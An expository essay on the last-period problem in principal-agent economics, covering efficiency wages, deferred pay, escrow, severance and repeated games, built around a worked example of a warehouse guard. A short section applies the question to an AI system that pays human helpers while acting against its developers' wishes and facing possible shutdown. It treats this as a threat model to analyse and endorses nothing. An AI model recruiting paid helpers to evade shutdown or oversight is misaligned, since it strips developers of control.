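# The last-period problem for paid agents of a principal whose survival is doubtful

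## Paid loyalty when the paymaster may not last

The last-period problem is that when cooperation rests on future reward, the reason to cooperate disappears once there is no future, and people who see the end coming may stop earlier. It arises wherever one party, which economists call the *principal*, hires, directs and pays another, the *agent*, to act for it. A principal can be a firm, a ruler or, at least in theory, an AI system.

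A warehouse guard's employer pays her every month and has promised her a large bonus in a year if her record is still clean. In December she hears that the firm may be gone by spring. This month's wage will probably arrive, and her duties are the same. But the bonus was most of what she stood to lose if the employer caught her sleeping or leaving the gate open for a friend, and it is now worth less to her. How much less, and whether people in her position behave worse, are separate questions, and the evidence on the second is mixed.

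### Why principals hold pay back

A principal that could see everything would have little use for promises, because it could pay for good work and refuse to pay for bad. Most work can't be observed so fully. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, retell a case from the docks of St. John's, Newfoundland, where the gangs staged accidents to steal cargo. Two crates fell out of a consignment of a hundred men's suits. The fork-lift driver stacked other goods to block the superintendent's view and form a changing room, and the men wore thirteen suits off the dock under their clothes.

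Sometimes the principal sees the agent shirk but cannot prove it. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, use the example of a security guard asleep on the job. The firm may know, but if no third party can verify it, no enforceable contract can dock her pay. The firm can instead pay her more than she could earn elsewhere and dismiss her when it finds her sleeping. Economists call this an efficiency wage, and the excess over what her next best job pays is her *rent*, which she loses if dismissed. The firm gains nothing by falsely accusing her of sleeping, since an equally skilled replacement costs the same.

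Deferred pay works in a similar way, except that the agent stands to lose money she has already earned. Akerlof and Katz picture it as a trust fund in which the firm holds wages the worker has earned but not yet received, and she loses them if the firm catches her shirking. In the best-known version, set out by Edward Lazear in 1979 and summarised by Balan in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, firms pay young workers less than they produce and older workers more. According to *Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (1982), one sign that older workers earn more than they produce is that employers are willing to pay them to leave.

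Akerlof and Katz's main objection to relying on the trust fund is that it starts out empty, so a newcomer has almost nothing to forfeit and may as well shirk. They conclude that firms which cannot demand a deposit on the first day will often do better to pay above the market wage than to tolerate the early shirking. In the guard's case, the end of the career matters more. The agent with the largest trust fund is the most reliable in ordinary times, but she also loses the most if the principal does not survive to pay it out.

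### A job of three months

Economists use *backward induction* to determine how well these incentives work when the job has an end. They work out what each side will do in the last period, then reason back from there to the first.

Suppose the guard's job lasts exactly three months and both sides know it. She earns 2,500 a month against 2,000 in her next best job, so her rent is 500. Sleeping through her shifts is worth 100 a month to her. Each month she sleeps, the employer has a one-in-four chance of finding out. If it does, it pays her for that month and then fires her.

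In month three she sleeps, because there is no month four to lose. In month two, sleeping would gain her 100 but carry a one-in-four chance of losing her month-three rent of at least 500. That is an average loss of at least 125, so she stays awake. In month one she has still more to lose, so she sleeps only in the last month.

So far the example has assumed that the guard is paid 2,500 in month three. But the employer knows that she will sleep that month whatever it pays her, so it has no reason to pay that much, or perhaps to employ her at all. As Fahn and colleagues explain, the incentive under an efficiency wage comes entirely from the promise of high pay later, and paying a high wage today does not commit the firm to paying one tomorrow. The guard can foresee this too, and if she will earn no rent in month three, she has nothing to lose by sleeping in month two, so she sleeps then as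 well. The employer therefore drops the premium for month two, and the same reasoning applies to month one, so in theory the arrangement fails from the start. Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris argue in *Time Flies*, a set of slides on repeated games, that a player deviates in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

The usual solution is to pay the agent something after the last period. Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, models a job in which every worker shirks in the final period, so the final payment has to be a pension, which the worker forfeits if the firm catches her shirking beforehand. Leaving interest aside, the pension must be worth at least the value of shirking divided by the chance of detection. For the guard, that is 100 divided by a quarter, or 400. A pension of 400 after month three gives her just enough reason to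 stay awake in all three months, and the employer can go back to paying the ordinary wage.

The year-end bonus in the opening example serves the same purpose as Lang's pension, but it also shifts the temptation to cheat from the guard to the employer. Once the guard has finished month three, the employer will get no more work from her and saves 400 by not paying. Fahn and colleagues make the general point that such payments turn a relationship in which both sides must be trustworthy into one in which only the payer must be. If no court will enforce the payment, the two sides have only a *relational contract*, an agreement that both keep because they value continuing the relationship.

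Real people are less ruthless than the guard in the example. Fahn and colleagues note that experiments since the 1950s have found players cooperating early in games whose length they know, where theory predicts no cooperation. A standard explanation, from Kreps and colleagues in 1982, is that each player suspects the other may be more cooperative than the theory assumes, so cooperating is worthwhile until the end is close. Backward induction assumes that people calculate perfectly and are sure that everyone else does, so it is a poor guide to when an actual guard would start to sleep.

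### The agent's last period and the principal's

Lang and Lazear wrote about retirement, where the agent leaves and the principal carries on. This case is easier because a firm that outlives its worker can pay her a pension. It also has some reason to pay, since its other workers see how it treats her. Akerlof and Katz rely on this reasoning when they assume that firms are honest. They argue that most business is repeat business and that a firm known to treat workers fairly can hire more cheaply.

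When the principal itself is about to end, these supports all fail together. Nobody is left to guarantee the pension, a good reputation with recruits no longer helps a firm that will not hire again, and every agent reaches the last period at the same time.

The date, however, is usually uncertain, which makes loyalty easier to sustain. The unravelling in the three-month job requires an end date that both sides know. Cheikbossian and colleagues give a standard game in which two players who cooperate earn 4 each per round. A player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 that round, and both earn 1 in every round after that. If players care about later rounds as much as the present one, cooperation can last as long as the chance of another round stays above one in four. A larger gain from betrayal would raise that threshold. A rumour that the firm may be gone by spring makes future work less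 likely for the guard but doesn't rule it out, so she could stay loyal even if the firm's chances of surviving fell quite a lot.

She is not the only guard, and this works against her. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a firm whose skilled workers are hard to replace. When one leaves, the firm's chance of success falls, and so does the value of everyone else's shares and bonuses, which may push the next one out. The paper calls this a worker run, by analogy with a bank run. Its opening case is Credit Suisse, which lost heavily in 2021 through its dealings with two failed firms, Archegos and Greensill Capital. Bankers who had no part in either affair left in large numbers because, in the words of a press report, "nobody wanted to be the last man standing". Two years later depositors ran too. Hoffmann and Vladimirov think the departures contributed to the collapse. That is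 plausible, but one bank with several other troubles is not enough to establish it. They also cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers, in which one resignation in a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of another. Some of that increase must come from teammates having the same bad manager.

Pay can help prevent a run, in which workers leave because others do. In an example from Hoffmann and Vladimirov, a firm with 100 shares promises 50 new ones to each of two workers who stay. If both stay, each owns a quarter of the firm. If one leaves, the other owns a third, and this larger stake makes up for part of what she loses from her colleague's departure, unless the firm ends up worth nothing.

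The workers in that model can only stay or leave. The guard can also keep drawing her wage while sleeping on duty or opening the gate for somebody who pays her more. Firms do worry about more than departures. Ellias (2024) reports that the car-rental company Hertz, while in bankruptcy, warned that the publicity could cause some employees to lose motivation and others to leave. The warning is evidence of what management feared, but it doesn't show how many employees lost motivation.

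### Two doubts

A guard who thinks "the firm may be gone by spring" is worried about the *survival probability*, s, which is the chance that the principal will exist and have money when the bonus falls due. The *honouring probability*, h, is the chance that a principal able to pay does pay what it promised. The guard collects only if the firm is able to pay and keeps its promise. A scrupulous firm on the edge of bankruptcy has a low s and a high h, while a thriving firm with a habit of finding fault just before bonus day has a high s and a low h.

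A worker loses her deferred pay whether the firm goes bankrupt or decides to "steal the bond", in Lang's phrase. He treats both risks as reducing the value of deferred pay to her, but they call for different remedies. For bankruptcy, he suggests something like public insurance for pensions. For theft, he considers limits on the employer's freedom to dismiss workers, and concedes that these would also protect workers who really had shirked.

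Under US bankruptcy law, an employer's creditors can't reach retirement accounts such as 401(k)s, according to the National Law Review, but they may be able to reach deferred compensation held outside such plans. The guard's bonus looks more like that deferred compensation, because the employer has promised the money but not set it aside.

The two doubts are also linked. A principal that expects to be gone next year has little reason to protect its reputation, so a fall in s can lower h. A principal that survives can use its supposed weakness as an excuse. Neumark and Stock (1999), in *Age Discrimination Laws and Labor Market Efficiency*, describe a firm that claims a slump in demand to shed older workers who have become expensive. The workers may never learn whether the slump was real, and in that case the lie does less harm to the firm's reputation.

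Neumark and Stock also have evidence that this suspicion affects pay. Several US states banned age discrimination before a federal ban took effect in 1968, and their laws made it harder for firms to break long-term understandings with older staff. Pay rose more steeply with age among people who entered the labour market under these laws, which is what we would expect if workers accept more deferred pay when they trust that they will receive it. The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe an unwritten contract and census data record workers' ages but not how long they have been with their firms.

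Escrow, where a third party holds the money until the work is done, would deal with both doubts. Neumark and Stock suspect that it is often too expensive, because the sum held for a worker whose pay rises steeply could be many times her current salary.

Workers seem to discount even healthy firms' promises somewhat. Lang argues that if forfeitable pay had no drawbacks, employers would make the forfeit enormous and stop supervising anyone. They do supervise, so it must have some drawback. Workers may fear that the firm will default or cheat, they may be impatient, or the firm may risk accusing an honest worker by mistake. The argument therefore doesn't show how much of the drawback comes from distrust.

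### Why ask this about AI

An AI system with no body or robots of its own can write, plan and move money, but it needs people for physical tasks such as carrying a box or opening a gate. It might pay them, as some AI systems already do. Both doubts then apply to it as principal. Its developers may switch it off or replace it before the bonus falls due, and if it survives and grows strong enough not to need its helpers, it may have no reason to pay them. Anyone trying to stop an AI system that was acting against its developers' wishes would want to know whether its paid helpers would leave once a shutdown looked likely or keep working until the last payment.

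Little evidence exists yet on people who work for an AI system under threat of shutdown, because the group is so new, so most of the evidence comes from other principals. In laboratory games, the experimenter sets the end date and the stakes and can trace a change in behaviour to one of them, but the sums are small and nobody's career depends on the outcome.

*Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) uses Swedish data to show that firms lose their most skilled workers as bankruptcy approaches. Cause is harder to establish because, as Babina points out in *Destructive Creation*, a decline in the business can cause the bankruptcy and can also lead workers to leave, or take the firm's assets, well before it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago finds that companies at higher risk of distress pay higher wages to keep people, which would hide some of the effect. Personnel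 records also seldom show which of the workers who stayed were shirking.

An announced plant closure comes close to a test of the last period with h kept high, because the date is known and the parent company often survives with a reputation to protect. When people expect a ruler to die or fall, betrayal itself can be observed, but the cases are few, and a courtier has to think about the next ruler as well as his pay. Experiments in which AI systems play games that end bear on h, since they suggest how such a principal might behave once it no longer needs anyone, but they cannot show what the guard would do.

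## What promised pay is worth when the payer may fail

The guard's bonus is worth less to her once the firm may fail by spring, and a short calculation can give the size of the loss. The calculation depends on what keeps her honest. Economists have three main models of this, which they built mostly for employers expected to last.

### Making dismissal hurt

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) set out the standard efficiency-wage model. Its workers are identical, live forever, care only about average gains, and either work or shirk. The firm can't infer effort from output, but it catches a shirker with a fixed probability and fires her. She then draws unemployment benefits until another firm hires her, and having been fired doesn't hurt her chances.

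In the guard's case, sleeping is worth 100 a month (call this c) and the monthly chance of detection is one in four (q), so losing the job must cost her at least c/q, or 400. For the loss to be that large, her wage must exceed the unemployment benefit plus the value of sleeping by at least

(c/q) × (a + b + i)

Here a is the monthly rate at which unemployed people find work, b is the monthly rate at which workers lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and i is the monthly interest rate. If finding a job takes ten months on average (a = 0.1), b is 0.02 and i is 0.01, the extra is 400 × (0.1 + 0.02 + 0.01), or 52 a month. If b rises to 0.2, the extra rises to 124. Shapiro and Stiglitz explain that a worker who will have to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". They were thinking of separations such as relocation, but bankruptcy would enter the algebra in the same way.

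The formula also shows why they think some unemployment is unavoidable. If the guard could immediately get an equally good job, a would be infinite and no wage would be high enough. Her rent therefore depends on the local job market as well as on her employer.

The alternative is to put the worker's own money at stake. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) applied this idea to officials who might take bribes. A guard who deposits 400 on her first day, and forfeits it if her employer catches her sleeping, has enough to lose from the start, so the employer does not need to pay her more than she could earn elsewhere.

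Lazear's scheme of low early pay and high later pay builds up the same deposit out of wages, but the worker has to believe that the firm will survive until the later years and will not cheat her then.

Some firms seem to defer part of their employees' pay. In *Monopsony and Backloaded Compensation*, Rubens and Silveira (2026) used surveys of roughly 500 American accounting firms a year from 2015 to 2024, excluding the four largest. They estimate that entry-level staff earn 38% less than the extra revenue they generate, and that employees earn substantially more than they generate after about 15 years. They attribute 42% of the entry-level gap to employers' power to hold wages down and the rest to deferred incentives. Their data were averages for groups of about 20 firms, so they could not follow individual careers. Still, the estimates suggest that a junior accountant in effect lends her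 firm a good part of her pay, and gets it back only if the firm survives and keeps her for about 15 years.

### Can withheld wages replace a deposit?

Critics of the efficiency wage argue that if workers could post bonds, firms would not need to pay above the market rate. Explicit bonds are very rare, though. Akerlof and Katz mention that when the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants between $250 and $1,000 for a training course, the case was unusual enough to make the newspapers in 1986. The critics reply that rising pay serves as an implicit bond.

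Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, answer that a new worker has not yet built up a trust fund of withheld pay. If the firm withholds 50 a month from the guard, she won't have 400 at risk until the end of the eighth month. Until then, she gains more by sleeping on the job than she stands to lose.

They also find that if a firm can't demand a deposit, a worker's total pay over her career should exceed what she could earn elsewhere by exactly c/q, here 400. The firm should pay all of it on the day she retires, so that she risks losing the full sum in every month she works. The extra 400 is a fixed cost of having an honest worker, however long she stays. It comes to less than 1 a month over 40 years, about 33 over one year, and about 133 over three months. A firm that expects to close soon has few months over which to spread it.

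Akerlof and Katz assume that the firm is honest, that interest is zero, and that a shirking worker produces nothing. They also list exceptions. A firm can start recruits in jobs that are easy to supervise and promote them once enough pay has accumulated. New workers may produce so little that their shirking hardly matters, and a worker who would find it expensive to change jobs already has something to lose.

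Shapiro and Stiglitz object that the firm may steal the worker's bond. If pay rises with time, it can do this by firing the worker just before the higher pay begins. They doubt that reputation prevents this, because job applicants seldom know an employer's record and can't tell which past dismissals were justified.

Akerlof and Katz expect most firms to protect their reputations. In their earlier paper they cite a study in which 75% of pensioners received at least one increase between 1973 and 1979, and say that many of the firms had no legal duty to pay them. The accounting data also suggest that deferred pay works in practice, at least in a settled profession. But both sides are discussing firms that are likely to survive. If the employer may fail, paying everything on the final day, the cheapest scheme in Akerlof and Katz's model, exposes the worker to the most risk.

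### The loyalty condition

Now suppose somebody makes the guard a one-time offer of a large sum g to leave the gate open one night. Her employer will certainly find out and fire her at the end of the month, but she will keep that month's wage and suffer no other punishment. As long as she keeps the job, she earns a rent of r a month.

If she takes the money, she gains g now but earns no rent from next month on. If she refuses, she may still receive next month's rent, r, but it is worth less than r to her today. She has to wait for it, and she values a sure payment of 1 next month at δ today. The employer must also survive, which has probability s, and then keep its word, which has probability h. Next month's rent is therefore worth kr today, where k = δ × s × h.

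To collect the rent for the month after, she needs all of this to go right twice, so it is worth k²r. The month after that is worth k³r, and so on. Call the total V:

V = kr + k²r + k³r + ...

Multiplying both sides by k gives the same series without its first term, so V − kV = kr, and

V = r × k/(1 − k)

She stays loyal if g is no larger than V. One comparison is enough because, if the firm survives, her position next month will be the same as it is now, so the right choice will be the same. Acemoglu (2024) uses the same shortcut in the lecture slides *Efficiency Wages* to derive Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition.

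The results below assume a rent of 100 a month, less than in the three-month example, with δ at 0.99 and a bribe of 1,000. They also assume that she has no doubt about the employer's honesty (h = 1).

| Monthly chance of survival (s) | Chance of lasting a year | Value today of her future rent | Does she refuse 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9,900 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 78% | 3,256 | Yes |
| 0.918 | 36% | about 1,000 | Only just |
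| 0.8 | 7% | 381 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 98 | No |

When the monthly risk of failure rises from nothing to 2%, her future rent loses two thirds of its value. But the rent was worth so much at the start that she still refuses the bribe until the firm's chance of lasting the year falls to little more than one in three. She would accept a bribe of 3,000 once that chance fell below about 76%.

Doubt about the employer's honesty has the same effect as doubt about its survival, since only the product of s and h matters. With s at 0.98 and h at 0.9, her future rent is worth about 689, so she takes the 1,000. At the same s, she stays loyal only if h is at least about 0.937. A 10% doubt has a large effect because it recurs every month and the formula treats a broken promise as the end of the arrangement. An employer with h at 0.9 has less than a three-in-ten chance of keeping its word for a full year.

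If a missed payment cost her only that month's rent, and the employer was just as likely as before to pay the next month, her future rent would be worth about 2,930 and she would easily refuse. So she needs to know whether a missed payment would be a lapse or the end of the arrangement.

Her loyalty also depends on the chance of detection. If the employer had only a one-in-four chance of identifying her, she would compare the 1,000 with a quarter of V, and the bribe would succeed even at s = 0.98. But the formula leaves out prosecution, conscience and what her next employer will think, all of which would make her more loyal than these figures suggest. It also holds s constant. The next section considers whether loyalty fails gradually or all at once when everyone can see s falling.

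The promised bonus adds to what she would lose. A bonus of 10,000 due in twelve months is worth 10,000 × k¹² today. If h is 1, that is about 6,956 when s is 0.98 and 609 when s is 0.8. When s is 0.8, her rent and bonus together are worth about 990, slightly less than a bribe of 1,000.

If she gets through that month without an offer and the firm survives, the bonus is a month closer and worth 769. With her rent of 381, the total is 1,150, which is enough to keep her honest. The total keeps rising until the day the firm pays, when it drops back to 381. A single bonus also gives the employer only one chance to break its promise. If the employer's honesty is in doubt only on that day, an h of 0.9 reduces the 6,956 to about 6,260.

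### What the employer can credibly promise

So far h has been the guard's guess. It depends on relational contracts, which Levin (2003) analysed in *Relational Incentive Contracts*. In these contracts, the value of the continuing relationship limits the total that a principal can credibly promise, because the principal would gain by breaking a larger promise. Levin found that, within this limit, the best contract can often take the same simple form in every period, and when effort is hidden it needs only two levels of pay.

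The employer faces a similar calculation. Suppose that keeping the guard is worth 400 a month more to the employer than any alternative, that it discounts the future as she does, and that she will leave if it doesn't pay the bonus. At s = 0.98, her future service is worth 400 × 32.56, or about 13,000, so paying her 10,000 is worthwhile. At s = 0.8, her future service is worth only about 1,520, so the employer would rather keep the money. If the guard understands this, she will value the promised bonus at less than the 609 calculated earlier, which took h to be 1. An employer with other guards who would leave if it cheated her has more to lose, but it has promised them bonuses too.

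An employer can even improve its chance of survival by breaking promises. *Stock Grants as a Commitment Device* (Clementi, Cooley and Wang, 2006) cites the reorganisation of US Airways in 2002, when a judge allowed the airline to end its pilots' pension plan to help it avoid liquidation. Ending the plan also made the pilots' jobs safer.

The guard also can't see how much the employer needs her. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied a principal who knows her own alternatives when the agent does not. If the principal sets the terms, her best strategy is to pretend that her alternatives are poor, which makes the promise of a large bonus believable, and then refuse to pay the bonus.

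### Other ways to pay

A firm in this position might raise the guard's pay. By the loyalty condition, the rent needed to outweigh a bribe of g is g(1 − k)/k. For a bribe of 1,000 with h at 1, that is about 31 a month at s = 0.98, 263 at s = 0.8 and 1,020 at s = 0.5. The increase deters the guard only through pay in future months, so it is another promise subject to the same doubts, and it must be largest when the firm is least likely to survive. The Chicago Fed's finding that companies at risk of distress pay more would fit this, although such companies may also pay more to stop people leaving.

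If the employer pays her the 10,000 today, its value to her no longer depends on s, on h, or on whether she keeps the job, so by opening the gate she would lose only her future rent, or nothing if the employer has paid her that in advance too. An advance may persuade somebody to start work for a principal she doesn't trust, but it can't keep her loyal afterwards unless the principal can get the money back.

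If the money is in escrow and creditors can't reach it, only the wait reduces its value, so 10,000 due in a year is worth 8,864 to her today, however weak the firm is. About 1,130 in escrow for a year would be enough to outweigh the bribe of 1,000, even without any rent. Clementi and colleagues object that locking up cash is wasteful because money raised from outside costs a firm more than money it already has. They report pressure in some European countries to relax rules that restrict firms' use of pension and severance funds. A struggling firm also may not have the cash to lock up.

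It is harder to settle who decides whether she has earned the money. If the holder returns it whenever the employer accuses her, the employer has the same reason to lie as one holding a bond. If the holder pays her regardless, the arrangement becomes an advance paid late. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that outsiders usually find it harder than the employer does to observe a worker's effort. Escrow therefore works better against betrayals that leave evidence, such as an open gate and an empty warehouse, than against sleeping on duty. Sending forfeited money to someone other than the employer would remove the employer's reason to accuse her falsely.

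When dishonesty is the only concern, shares are a cheaper remedy. In the two-period model of Clementi and colleagues, a firm that can promise only cash will never pay a manager more in the second period than it would cost to replace him. He knows this, so any long-term contract amounts to two short ones. If he already owns shares, he keeps them when he is fired. The owners would then have to pay his replacement and still share the profits with the old manager, so they have less reason to fire him. This raises h but does nothing for s, since shares in a firm that fails are usually worth little or nothing.

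A third party can also guarantee the bonus. If a parent company or bank promises to pay when the employer can't, and the guard thinks that promise is 95% reliable, the bonus is worth about 8,451 to her even at s = 0.8. But at that s the employer has a 93% chance of failing before the bonus falls due, compared with 22% at s = 0.98, and a guarantor who knew this would charge nearly the whole sum. An employer can afford a guarantee before people start to doubt its survival, but probably not afterwards. The guarantor would also have to judge whether the guard was loyal, as an escrow holder would.

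The table shows how much of a reward of 10,000, due in twelve months, the guard would lose by betraying her employer today. It assumes that h is 1 and leaves out her monthly rent.

| Form of payment | Loss if s = 0.98 | Loss if s = 0.8 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured promise | 6,956 | 609 | Loses its force as the firm weakens |
| Payment in advance | 0 | 0 | Leaves her nothing to lose |
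| Escrow | 8,864 | 8,864 | Ties up cash and needs a judge of her conduct |
| Guarantee, 95% reliable | 8,768 | 8,451 | Expensive once failure looks likely |

Severance pay differs from all of these because it falls due when the rent stops. Suppose that the firm owes her a sum X if it closes and she has not betrayed it, and that the money is certain to be there. In any month the firm either survives, and she collects her rent and carries on, or it closes and she collects X. The value of staying loyal becomes

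V = (kr + δ(1 − s)X)/(1 − k)

To outweigh the bribe of 1,000, X must be about 650 at s = 0.8 and 920 at s = 0.5. A severance payment of 1,010 is enough at any s, even if the firm is certain to close next month, provided the guard can be sure of receiving it. A firm that closes because it has run out of money can't pay severance unless it set the sum aside earlier, so the guard needs escrow or a guarantor as well. The firm must also withhold the payment from guards it has caught, because money that everyone receives on leaving makes dismissal a weaker deterrent, as unemployment benefit does in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model.

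*Severance pay in an optimal contract* (Grochulski, Wong and Zhang, 2022) works out how a firm should use severance when an outside shock may destroy the job at any time. In the model, an agent on probation gets none, and an agent in early career gets some, though less than the job was worth. An agent late in her career gets more than the job was worth, so she gains when it disappears. The reason is particular to the model, in which agents owed a great deal become too comfortable to motivate, and severance lets the firm pay them without making them harder to motivate.

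The paper cites other models, without this feature, in which the best severance is zero. It also finds that a higher risk of closure limits how far a firm can defer pay, which fits the guard's arithmetic. Grochulski and colleagues say their theory fits the large payments that Hertz and the retailer JCPenney made to executives just before filing for bankruptcy in 2020. But the payments would look the same if the executives had seen bankruptcy coming and taken the money for themselves.

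Severance of more than 10,000 would make the guard better off if the firm closed than if it survived, because her rent would be worth 10,000 if it were certain to continue for ever. She would then have a reason to help bring about the closure. Grochulski and colleagues avoid this danger by assuming that nothing the agent does can cause the closure, but that assumption would be unsafe for a guard who holds the keys to the warehouse.

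## When cooperation collapses before the end and when it does not

The guard's calculation assumed that the employer's monthly chance of survival never changes. In a failing firm that chance usually falls, and she can anticipate this. Suppose it is 0.98 this month and falls by 0.02 every month. Her future rent of 100 a month is then worth about 714 today, compared with 3,256 if the chance stayed at 0.98. She would already take a bribe of 1,000, even though the firm will almost certainly still exist next month.

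If the employer keeps paying her premium whatever it expects her to do, her loyalty declines gradually. The bribe needed to turn her falls from 714 now to 636 next month and 569 the month after. But an employer that can work this out won't pay for loyalty it no longer gets. Suppose everybody knows that a thief will offer 500 every month. If the premium continued, she would refuse until the fifth month. The employer therefore drops the premium in the fifth month. The arrangement then unravels back to today, as it did in the three-month job, and her loyalty fails all at once while the firm is still fairly safe.

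Which of the two happens depends on what each side knows and what choices it has.

### A last round that both sides know

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) uses a version in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and nothing if both betray. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator loses 3. In any single round, betrayal therefore earns a player 3 more than cooperation, whatever the other does.

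If they play 20 rounds and both know the number, then by backward induction both betray in every round. Each earns nothing instead of 40, and the result would be the same with 2,000 rounds.

Numbers show how little doubt about the other player it takes for the explanation from Kreps and colleagues to work. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the other player is a committed cooperator, who cooperates until somebody betrays him and never again after that. A selfish player who betrays him now gets at most 5, and nothing later. If she instead cooperates until he betrays her, she earns 2 a round to the end against the committed type and loses at most 3 against a selfish one. With n rounds left, cooperating is worth at least

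0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 3

which is more than 5 once n reaches 39. A selfish opponent will imitate the committed type, because betrayal would give him away. In a game of 1,000 rounds, cooperation therefore lasts for more than 950 of them. If the chance of a committed type is only one in a hundred, the player needs 399 rounds left instead of 39.

Benoît and Krishna add that the doubt need only be about behaviour near the end. They describe this as allowing for senility, whereas earlier work had allowed for irrationality.

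Cooperation is difficult to sustain with a failing principal because few rounds remain. With six left, the same cautious calculation requires a better than even chance that the other side is committed. An employer with a long record of keeping its word might meet that threshold, but a new one would not.

Unravelling also requires the last round to have only one stable outcome, meaning one where neither side would gain by changing only its own action. Benoît and Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation becomes possible when each player has a better and a worse stable outcome, because the players can reserve the better one for those who have behaved well. If the game is long enough and the players are patient enough, this supports almost any result that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others could impose.

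In their later paper's example, two players each pay a small sum into a joint bank account at the start, and each deposit grows to 4 by the end. Each player then names a division of the 8, and they receive it only if they name the same one. Naming 4 each is stable, and so is naming 8 for one and nothing for the other, since the player due nothing can't gain by naming something else. A player who betrays in the last ordinary round gains 3 but can lose 4 if both then name the division that gives the betrayer nothing, so neither betrays.

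The sum at the end doesn't need to grow with the length of the relationship. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give on retirement may work this way, though it is small compared with a lifetime's wages. A reference might do the same for the guard. Her manager can write or refuse one with little effort, and unlike the bonus, it can be worth something after the firm has gone. Money in a joint account would help only if the firm's creditors couldn't take it.

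### A chance of continuing that keeps falling

A declining firm usually has no known last day, only a shrinking chance of lasting another month. Benoît and Krishna consider a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round, in which the chance of another round falls from near certainty towards one half without reaching it. If the payoff for betraying a cooperator is 4, cooperation can continue for as long as the game does, but if it is 5, nobody cooperates even in the first round, however slowly the chance falls.

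When the chance of another round is close to one half, all future cooperation is worth about 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), or 2. This is just enough to offset the gain of 2 from a betrayal that pays 4, but not the gain of 3 from one that pays 5. If betrayal pays 5, cooperation becomes impossible once the chance of another round drops below about 0.6. Both players can work out when this will happen, and cooperation ends then as it would in a known last round. A principal can therefore lose its agents' loyalty long before it fails.

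Cooperation lasts only if both sides value the future enough. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor 2010) starts from the case where the players discount the future differently. In that case, an arrangement in which one betrayal ends cooperation for good holds only if each player's discount factor is above a threshold. A guard who expects to stay for years therefore can't sustain it with an employer who expects to be gone within months.

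*Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) examines the case in which the chance of continuing falls to zero. If the players have a limited number of possible actions and betrayal is the only stable outcome of a single round, cooperation fails, because the gain from betraying has a minimum size and the future eventually becomes worth less than that. Cooperation can survive when players can choose how much to cooperate, because they can reduce the gain from betraying as the value of the future falls.

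Suppose two people do each other favours, and a favour worth v to the receiver costs the giver v²/1,000. A favour worth 100 costs 10, and one worth 50 costs only 2.50. Halving the favour halves the benefit but cuts the temptation to skip it by three quarters.

Now suppose the chance of a second round is 1/4, the chance of a third (if they reach the second) is 1/8, the chance of a fourth (if they reach the third) is 1/16, and so on. They exchange favours worth 100, then 50, then 25, halving each time, and stop for good if either skips one. Skipping the first favour saves 10 but gives up a one-in-four chance of a net 47.50, worth about 11.90 on average. Skipping the second saves 2.50 but gives up about 3.05. In every later round, skipping also gives up more than it saves, so neither ever skips.

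The fall must not be too fast. Write δ₂ for the chance of reaching round two, δ₃ for the chance of going from there to round three, and so on. Since the temptation grows with the square of the favour, the largest favour that can hold in any round depends on the square root of the next round's. Working backwards, the largest favour in round one is roughly proportional to

√δ₂ × ⁴√δ₃ × ⁸√δ₄ × ...

Cooperation can exist if this product is above zero. Taking logarithms gives Bernheim and Dasgupta's condition, as Benoît and Krishna restate it, that the sum of ln δₜ/2ᵗ over all rounds must not diverge to minus infinity. Each round counts for half as much as the one before, so very poor prospects far ahead do little harm.

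By this standard, a chance that falls tenfold every round (0.1, 0.01, 0.001) falls slowly enough, but one whose number of decimal places doubles every round (0.1, 0.01, 0.0001, 0.00000001) falls too fast. A certain end date also fails the standard, because the chance is zero at that date, which makes the whole product zero.

Benoît and Krishna show that the small favours that survive in the decline are enough to keep much greater cooperation from unravelling in the stable period before it, provided that period is long and the players are patient. The result needs payoffs that change smoothly with effort, and a single-round outcome that both players would like to improve on.

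The guard faces both kinds of choice. On this theory, her alertness on her rounds, which can vary by degree, would decline gradually as the firm's prospects worsened. Opening the gate for a thief is an all-or-nothing choice, and there her loyalty could end suddenly and early.

### A deadline that only one side knows

In all these games both sides have the same information about the future. A real employer may know its closing date months before the staff do, and an employee may have accepted another job without telling anyone. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024) models two partners who each privately know their own deadline for leaving. The partnership ends when the first of them leaves. In each round a partner can work or shirk. Working lowers that partner's payoff by P and raises the other's by a larger amount, R.

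If the partners' leaving dates are unrelated, cooperation lasts until the final round. A partner who must leave after the next round will shirk in that round, but she still works now because her colleague probably leaves later and will work next round only if she hasn't shirked. Backward induction doesn't work here because he doesn't know that she is about to leave. Salmi's condition is that the chance of both partners staying from one round to the next is at least P/R, the ratio of cost to benefit. With a cost of 100 and a benefit of 200, each partner must have at least a 71% chance of staying.

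The partners' deadlines coincide when they have a common cause, such as the failure of the firm that employs them both. Let α be the probability that they coincide. The simple rule of working until somebody shirks can hold only if α is below (R − P)/(R + P), which is one third in this example. Above that, a partner near her deadline thinks her colleague is probably near his too and will shirk next round whatever she does, so she may as well shirk now.

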